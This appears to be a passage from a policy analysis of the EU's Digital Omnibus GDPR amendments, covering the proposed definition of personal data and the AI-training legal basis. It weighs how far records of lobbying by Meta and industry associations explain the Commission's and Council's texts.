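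The AI article could also help small firms. It would cover scraped data as well as data from a company's own platform, so a start-up without users could rely on it. A small firm may also value a clear legal basis more than a large one does, because it cannot afford a long legal dispute. But firms of any size would still need to carry out the balancing test, and the Council's request for a report on smaller businesses suggests it sees a possible problem for them.

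These arguments are about incentives, and the available figures do little to test them. PPC Land reports that the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, including the changes to cookie rules, so it does not show how the gains from the AI provisions would be divided between Meta and a European start-up.

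In a survey by Ireland's Compliance Institute, a professional body, 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The GDPR already permits this in some cases, so some respondents may have been objecting to the present law as much as to the proposal.

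The regulators regret that the Commission did not produce a full impact assessment, which might have supplied better evidence. They think the Commission paid too little attention to possible harm to fundamental rights, according to PPC Land. They recommend examining the effects in the next regular GDPR reviews. The Dutch government complained in December 2025 that it could not judge whether the changes were proportionate without such assessments and the regulators' opinion. noyb criticises the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights or directly involving the EU's expert group on data protection.

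The Commission calls the changes targeted, which makes the lack of an impact assessment easier to defend, since a technical clarification needs less study than a new policy. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) disputes this description, arguing that the proposal alters the GDPR's scope, its legal bases and its protection of sensitive data. The Court of Justice has held that lawmakers may skip an impact assessment only if they have enough information to judge whether a measure is appropriate. If the changes become law, someone could challenge them in court by arguing that lawmakers lacked that information.

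Parliament may fill part of the gap first with a targeted impact assessment, which its lead negotiators were awaiting in July, according to Barczentewicz. By then, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Some would delete the AI provisions, and others would broaden them.

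## What the lobbying records show

Much of the lobbying over the Digital Omnibus is on the public record, because the Commission publishes replies to its consultations and some governments register the papers that companies send them. In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared such papers with the Commission's text in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, and concluded that large technology companies had got much of what they wanted. The papers are good evidence of what companies asked for, but weaker evidence of why the Commission acted, because a court ruling, a regulators' opinion and several governments were pushing in a similar direction.

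### What companies asked for

The clearest early request for an AI provision came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. In its October 2025 reply to the Commission's consultation, CCIA Europe (2025) argued that developers train language models on large amounts of public information, much as search engines process it. National data protection authorities disagree about whether legitimate interest covers scraping and training, and CCIA blamed this disagreement for delayed product launches. It wanted lawmakers to go beyond the EDPB's non-binding opinion and "reaffirm" legitimate interest as a legal basis.

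CCIA also wanted the law to permit the use of manifestly public sensitive data and to recognise the development of general-purpose AI models as scientific research. Its GDPR recommendations did not mention the definition of personal data.

DigitalEurope, another association that the large US companies belong to, did bring up the definition of personal data. In a request quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, it asked lawmakers to clarify that pseudonymised data is not personal when recipients "cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". It also wanted them to reinforce legitimate interest as a basis for developing products, including AI models.

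Meta's own reply to the consultation (Meta, 2025) had broader aims. It complained that regulators treat data protection as an absolute right and have made personal data a "toxic" asset. Meta wanted the GDPR's first article to name innovation and economic interests as objectives. It also wanted a central EU body to interpret the law, which more than 40 authorities now enforce. In support, it cited Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who had quoted research finding that the GDPR raised data costs by about 20% for EU firms compared with US ones. The five GDPR reforms in Meta's summary do not include a narrower definition of personal data or a legal basis for AI training.

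DOT Europe, which also represents large technology companies, wrote to the Danish government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025. In the passage that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote, DOT Europe argued that Article 9 makes AI development difficult, particularly in healthcare, because models need sensitive data to be accurate, fair and culturally relevant.

European companies made similar complaints. In March, EAIF (2026), a forum for European AI start-ups, listed "overbroad interpretations of personal data" and unclear legal bases for AI development among the burdens on its members. It argued that European AI sovereignty requires a clearer legal foundation. Critics of the proposal, however, expect it to deepen dependence on US companies.

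### Meta's amendments

A month after the Commission published its proposal, Meta sent Estonia's justice ministry 29 pages of suggested changes in a document titled *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). The ministry registered it as a public document on 18 December 2025. In the covering email, dated 17 December, a Meta representative mentioned a conversation the two sides had begun in the spring and asked for a call before the end of the year.

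Meta backed the new definition of personal data "with small additions", at least one of which could matter a lot. Under the Commission's text, information is not personal for an organisation that "cannot identify" the person. Meta preferred "is not reasonably able to identify", judged by the means the organisation would probably use "in practice" and by factors including cost, technology, time and "the safeguards applied to the processing". Meta argued that this would encourage encryption and pseudonymisation. But a company that kept names in one department and coded records in another might then cite its own access controls to argue that it cannot identify anyone. The EDPB and EDPS later warned about this kind of arrangement.

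Meta also proposed extending the sentence on later recipients. The Commission wanted to disregard a potential future recipient's ability to identify people, and Meta wanted to disregard the sender's ability as well. This second change is closer to *EDPS v SRB*, where only the sender held the key to identifying people.

Meta called Article 88c "pivotal" because it would turn the EDPB's guidance into binding law, but wanted to shorten the article. It objected to the exception for national laws that require consent because it thought the exception would lead to different rules in different countries. It considered the reference to children unnecessary because the balancing test already protects vulnerable groups. It also opposed listing specific safeguards, arguing that the GDPR's general duties are enough and that a fixed list could stifle innovation.

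The Commission's list of safeguards includes an unconditional right to object. Deleting the list would leave people with only the weaker right to object in Article 21. The Council's version would have the same effect.

### The campaigners' comparison

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl went through the package provision by provision. For each one, they quoted the proposed wording, described the harm they expected, and quoted the industry's consultation replies, letters, position papers and documents from Germany's lobby register. They matched the Commission's proposed definition of personal data with DigitalEurope's request and reported that Microsoft's German subsidiary had lobbied for a similar change. They called AI training a "top priority" of the industry's lobbying and quoted CCIA, DigitalEurope and DOT Europe on it.

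Both groups campaign against the proposal, and they end their analysis by calling on Parliament and governments to reject it. They quote CCIA accurately, but they select evidence that favours their conclusion. They quote Article 88c only as far as the reference to legitimate interest, leaving out the balancing test and the safeguards that follow, some of which Meta was trying to remove. They also discuss the cookie rules without mentioning Article 88b, under which browsers would automatically send people's privacy choices to websites. CCIA had asked the Commission not to introduce browser-level consent, and Meta wanted the article deleted.

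The Commission's proposal on sensitive data also matches the lobbying less closely than it appears to. DOT Europe argued that AI models need such data, but the proposed exception covers only sensitive data that a developer has tried to keep out.

According to the two groups, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, an increase of about a third. These sums cover all the industry's EU lobbying, including on competition, online content and the AI Act, so they do not show how much companies spent on the Omnibus. With budgets of this size, the industry can afford to follow a long negotiating text through every draft, which few of its opponents can.

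The groups also counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of the European Parliament whom they class as far right, from the ECR, Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations political groups. They counted one in the previous parliamentary term. In the week of 8 December 2025, Meta met four of these members, and most of the meeting entries mentioned the Digital Omnibus.

The rise is striking, but these parties also won more seats in the 2024 election, and the groups give no figures for Meta's meetings with other parties. The count starts with the parliamentary term in 2024, so it covers time before the proposal existed. Meetings with members of Parliament are also poor evidence of how the Commission wrote its draft. They may matter more for the vote in Parliament. The two groups say far-right parties there quickly supported the Commission.

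The Business and Human Rights Centre's web page *EU* records who replied to the allegations. The Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five industry associations to respond to the Omnibus analysis, and none of the three companies did. Apple, Snap and TikTok replied to a separate report from February, in which Corporate Europe Observatory accused companies of lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on addictive design. DigitalEurope rejected that report's claims. The Centre publishes one joint reply from anyone who comments on both reports, so DigitalEurope's reply may also cover the Omnibus.

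### Other possible sources of the two changes

A legal text can match a company's request because the company persuaded the lawmaker, or because both drew on the same source. The Court of Justice and the EDPB are obvious common sources here, and governments are another. Germany sent the Commission its *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025) on 23 October 2025. The proposal separates changes for the Omnibus itself from subjects for a later, deeper reform.

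| Date | Source | Definition of personal data | Legal basis for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | EDPB opinion | Not its subject | Legitimate interest can support training, case by case |
| 4 September 2025 | Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* | Coded data need not be personal for every holder | Not its subject |
| October 2025 | CCIA Europe | No request | Go beyond the EDPB's non-binding opinion |
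| 23 October 2025 | German Government | Write the ruling into the GDPR, in the later reform | Examine whether AI needs separate legal bases, in the later reform |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal | New definition for any information | Article 88c |

The Court's ruling explains most of the similarity between DigitalEurope's request and the Commission's definition of personal data, because DigitalEurope asked for essentially what the Court decided. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do not date the request, but even if it came before the September 2025 ruling, the Court had already taken a similar approach in *Breyer* in 2016. DigitalEurope's wording is also closer to the Council's Article 25a than to the Commission's definition, because the wording and Article 25a both cover only pseudonymised data held by a recipient.

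A request for something the Court had not decided would be better evidence of influence. noyb thought the leaked draft seemed to go further than the judgment, or at least to codify only its expansive elements, and the EDPB and EDPS later said that the sentence on later recipients contradicts the judgment. But CCIA had not asked for that sentence, and neither had DigitalEurope in the passage quoted. Meta defended and extended it only after the Commission had published it. These papers therefore do least to explain the most disputed part of the definition.

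Germany called it "crucial" to incorporate the ruling, but suggested wording that would have stated that anonymous information is not personal data and then defined anonymisation, with pseudonymisation as one possible way to achieve it. In January 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Germany welcomed the Commission's attempt but took seriously the concern that parts of it misstated the case law. Germany's support for the principle therefore does not explain the Commission's drafting.

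The case for industry influence is stronger on the AI article. The EDPB's opinion accounts for what the article says about legitimate interest, and CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) describes the article as codifying that opinion. But the opinion does not explain why the Commission decided to legislate, which the EDPB considers unnecessary. CCIA had asked for binding certainty only weeks earlier. The Commission moved at the pace the industry wanted and faster than Germany had requested. Germany had asked it only to examine separate legal bases for AI where developers could not feasibly comply with the existing rules.

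The dates are also evidence against the October papers being the source of the text. noyb had analysed a leaked draft by 10 November, less than four weeks after Meta's submission of 14 October and 18 days after the German paper. The Commission may have started drafting before it received either paper. It may also have heard the same arguments earlier in meetings, as the Estonian ministry apparently did from Meta in the spring.

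Companies can also influence a government that then makes its own proposals to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl give an example from another part of the package, which limits people's right to request a copy of their data. On 16 August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse requests that would take "disproportionate effort". Germany, which had consulted interested parties, used the same phrase in October in its own proposal on excessive requests. Google may have influenced that proposal, but Germany also complained that people misuse the right for purposes unrelated to data protection, and the Commission's version rests on that argument rather than on disproportionate effort.

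In its consultation reply, the Danish Government (2025) also urged the Commission to be "open-minded and bold" about simplifying the EU's digital rules.

### Reactions to the proposal and the Council's drafts

The industry did not treat the proposal as a victory. Meta called the clarifications on personal data and AI "positive but insufficient" and complained that the Commission had not given regulators a clear mandate to consider innovation, one of Meta's main requests in October. The Brussels Times' *Fewer cookies* reported that CCIA wanted the Commission "to be bolder", while DigitalEurope welcomed an "important first step". These statements show that companies did not get everything they asked for. But they are weak evidence that companies had no influence, because lobbyists who have won something still have good reason to ask for more before lawmakers settle the text.

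Some European businesses were more willing to claim success. In *EU listens to Nordic GDPR proposals, but several questions remain* (November 2025), the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv counted the use of pseudonymised data and of sensitive data for AI training among the package's improvements. It also said the package fell short of the EU's own simplification targets.

Business groups became more critical as the Council rewrote the text. In March, BusinessEurope had already expressed unease in *Ensuring Effective Burden Reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) about the direction of the talks. On 2 June, the Swedish confederation Svenskt Näringsliv protested in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Later that month, it joined ten other national federations, including those of Germany, France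 and Italy, in calling the Council's draft of 18 June "unacceptable". In the *Joint Business Statement* (2026), the eleven federations described the new definition and the other GDPR changes as the most meaningful simplification in the package.

The federations also complained that companies can hardly use sensitive data, "even where data is highly de-identified". The Commission's exception for residual data would not have solved that problem.

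The Council's rejection of the new definition seems to show the limits of business influence, but the federations got part of what they wanted. They had argued that pseudonymised data should be non-personal for anyone without reasonable means of identifying people, and Article 25a now provides roughly that for third parties. They got more on the AI article. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) described restoring the article as its signatories' "priority" and argued that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty. An Irish draft containing the article leaked the same month, and the member states approved the article in October. This order of events is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with pressure from governments such as Germany's, which noyb says wanted to go further than the Irish draft.

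Opponents of the proposal lobbied the same institutions, often at the same time. EDRi (2025) responded to the Commission's consultation on 14 October, the same day as Meta. Before the proposal appeared, noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent the Commission an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens*. On 16 December, the day before Meta emailed the Estonian ministry, the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, asking them to keep the GDPR's protections (*Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals*, 2025). More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions also called for an end to attempts to reopen the GDPR (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, 2026).

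The Council's version matches requests from these groups, but that doesn't prove they influenced it. EDRi, for instance, asked for an unchanged definition and a stricter test for sensitive data, and got both. The Council also had its own reasons, such as the Cypriot presidency's worry about supervision.

### Complaints about conflicts of interest and access

The dispute over lobbying in Parliament has centred on Aura Salla, whom the industry committee appointed in February 2026 as its rapporteur, or lead negotiator, on the Digital Omnibus. She was Meta's public policy director and head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023. On 25 February, Transparency International EU and six other organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, asked the committee's coordinators to withdraw the appointment.

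In the letter, which Engelbrecht-Bogdanov published, the organisations write that Salla led Meta's lobbying team and lobbied EU institutions extensively on privacy rules for the company, and that many of her former colleagues still lobby members of Parliament. The organisations add that she met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025, and that she did not list her work there as a potential conflict of interest in her declaration as rapporteur. In their view, Parliament's code of conduct required her to do so. They also point out that Meta has received seven fines totalling €2.6 billion in five years under the GDPR, which she would help to revise.

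Salla left Meta more than two and a half years before the Commission published its proposal, so her appointment has no bearing on how the Commission wrote it. The organisations are concerned about the next stage, because a rapporteur drafts the committee's text and negotiates compromises. This gives her more influence than an ordinary member, but the civil liberties committee shares responsibility for the file and Parliament as a whole must approve the result. The letter documents her career and contacts with Meta but does not identify any amendment she proposed on the company's behalf.

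The Brussels Times reported in November 2025 that Corporate Europe Observatory had accused the Commission of working directly with technology lobbyists on the changes to the digital rules. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The organisations behind the February letter cite a recent Ombudsman inquiry as support for their claim that the Commission rushed its omnibus proposals and did not follow its own law-making rules. They do not present that inquiry as a ruling on the complaint about lobbyists.
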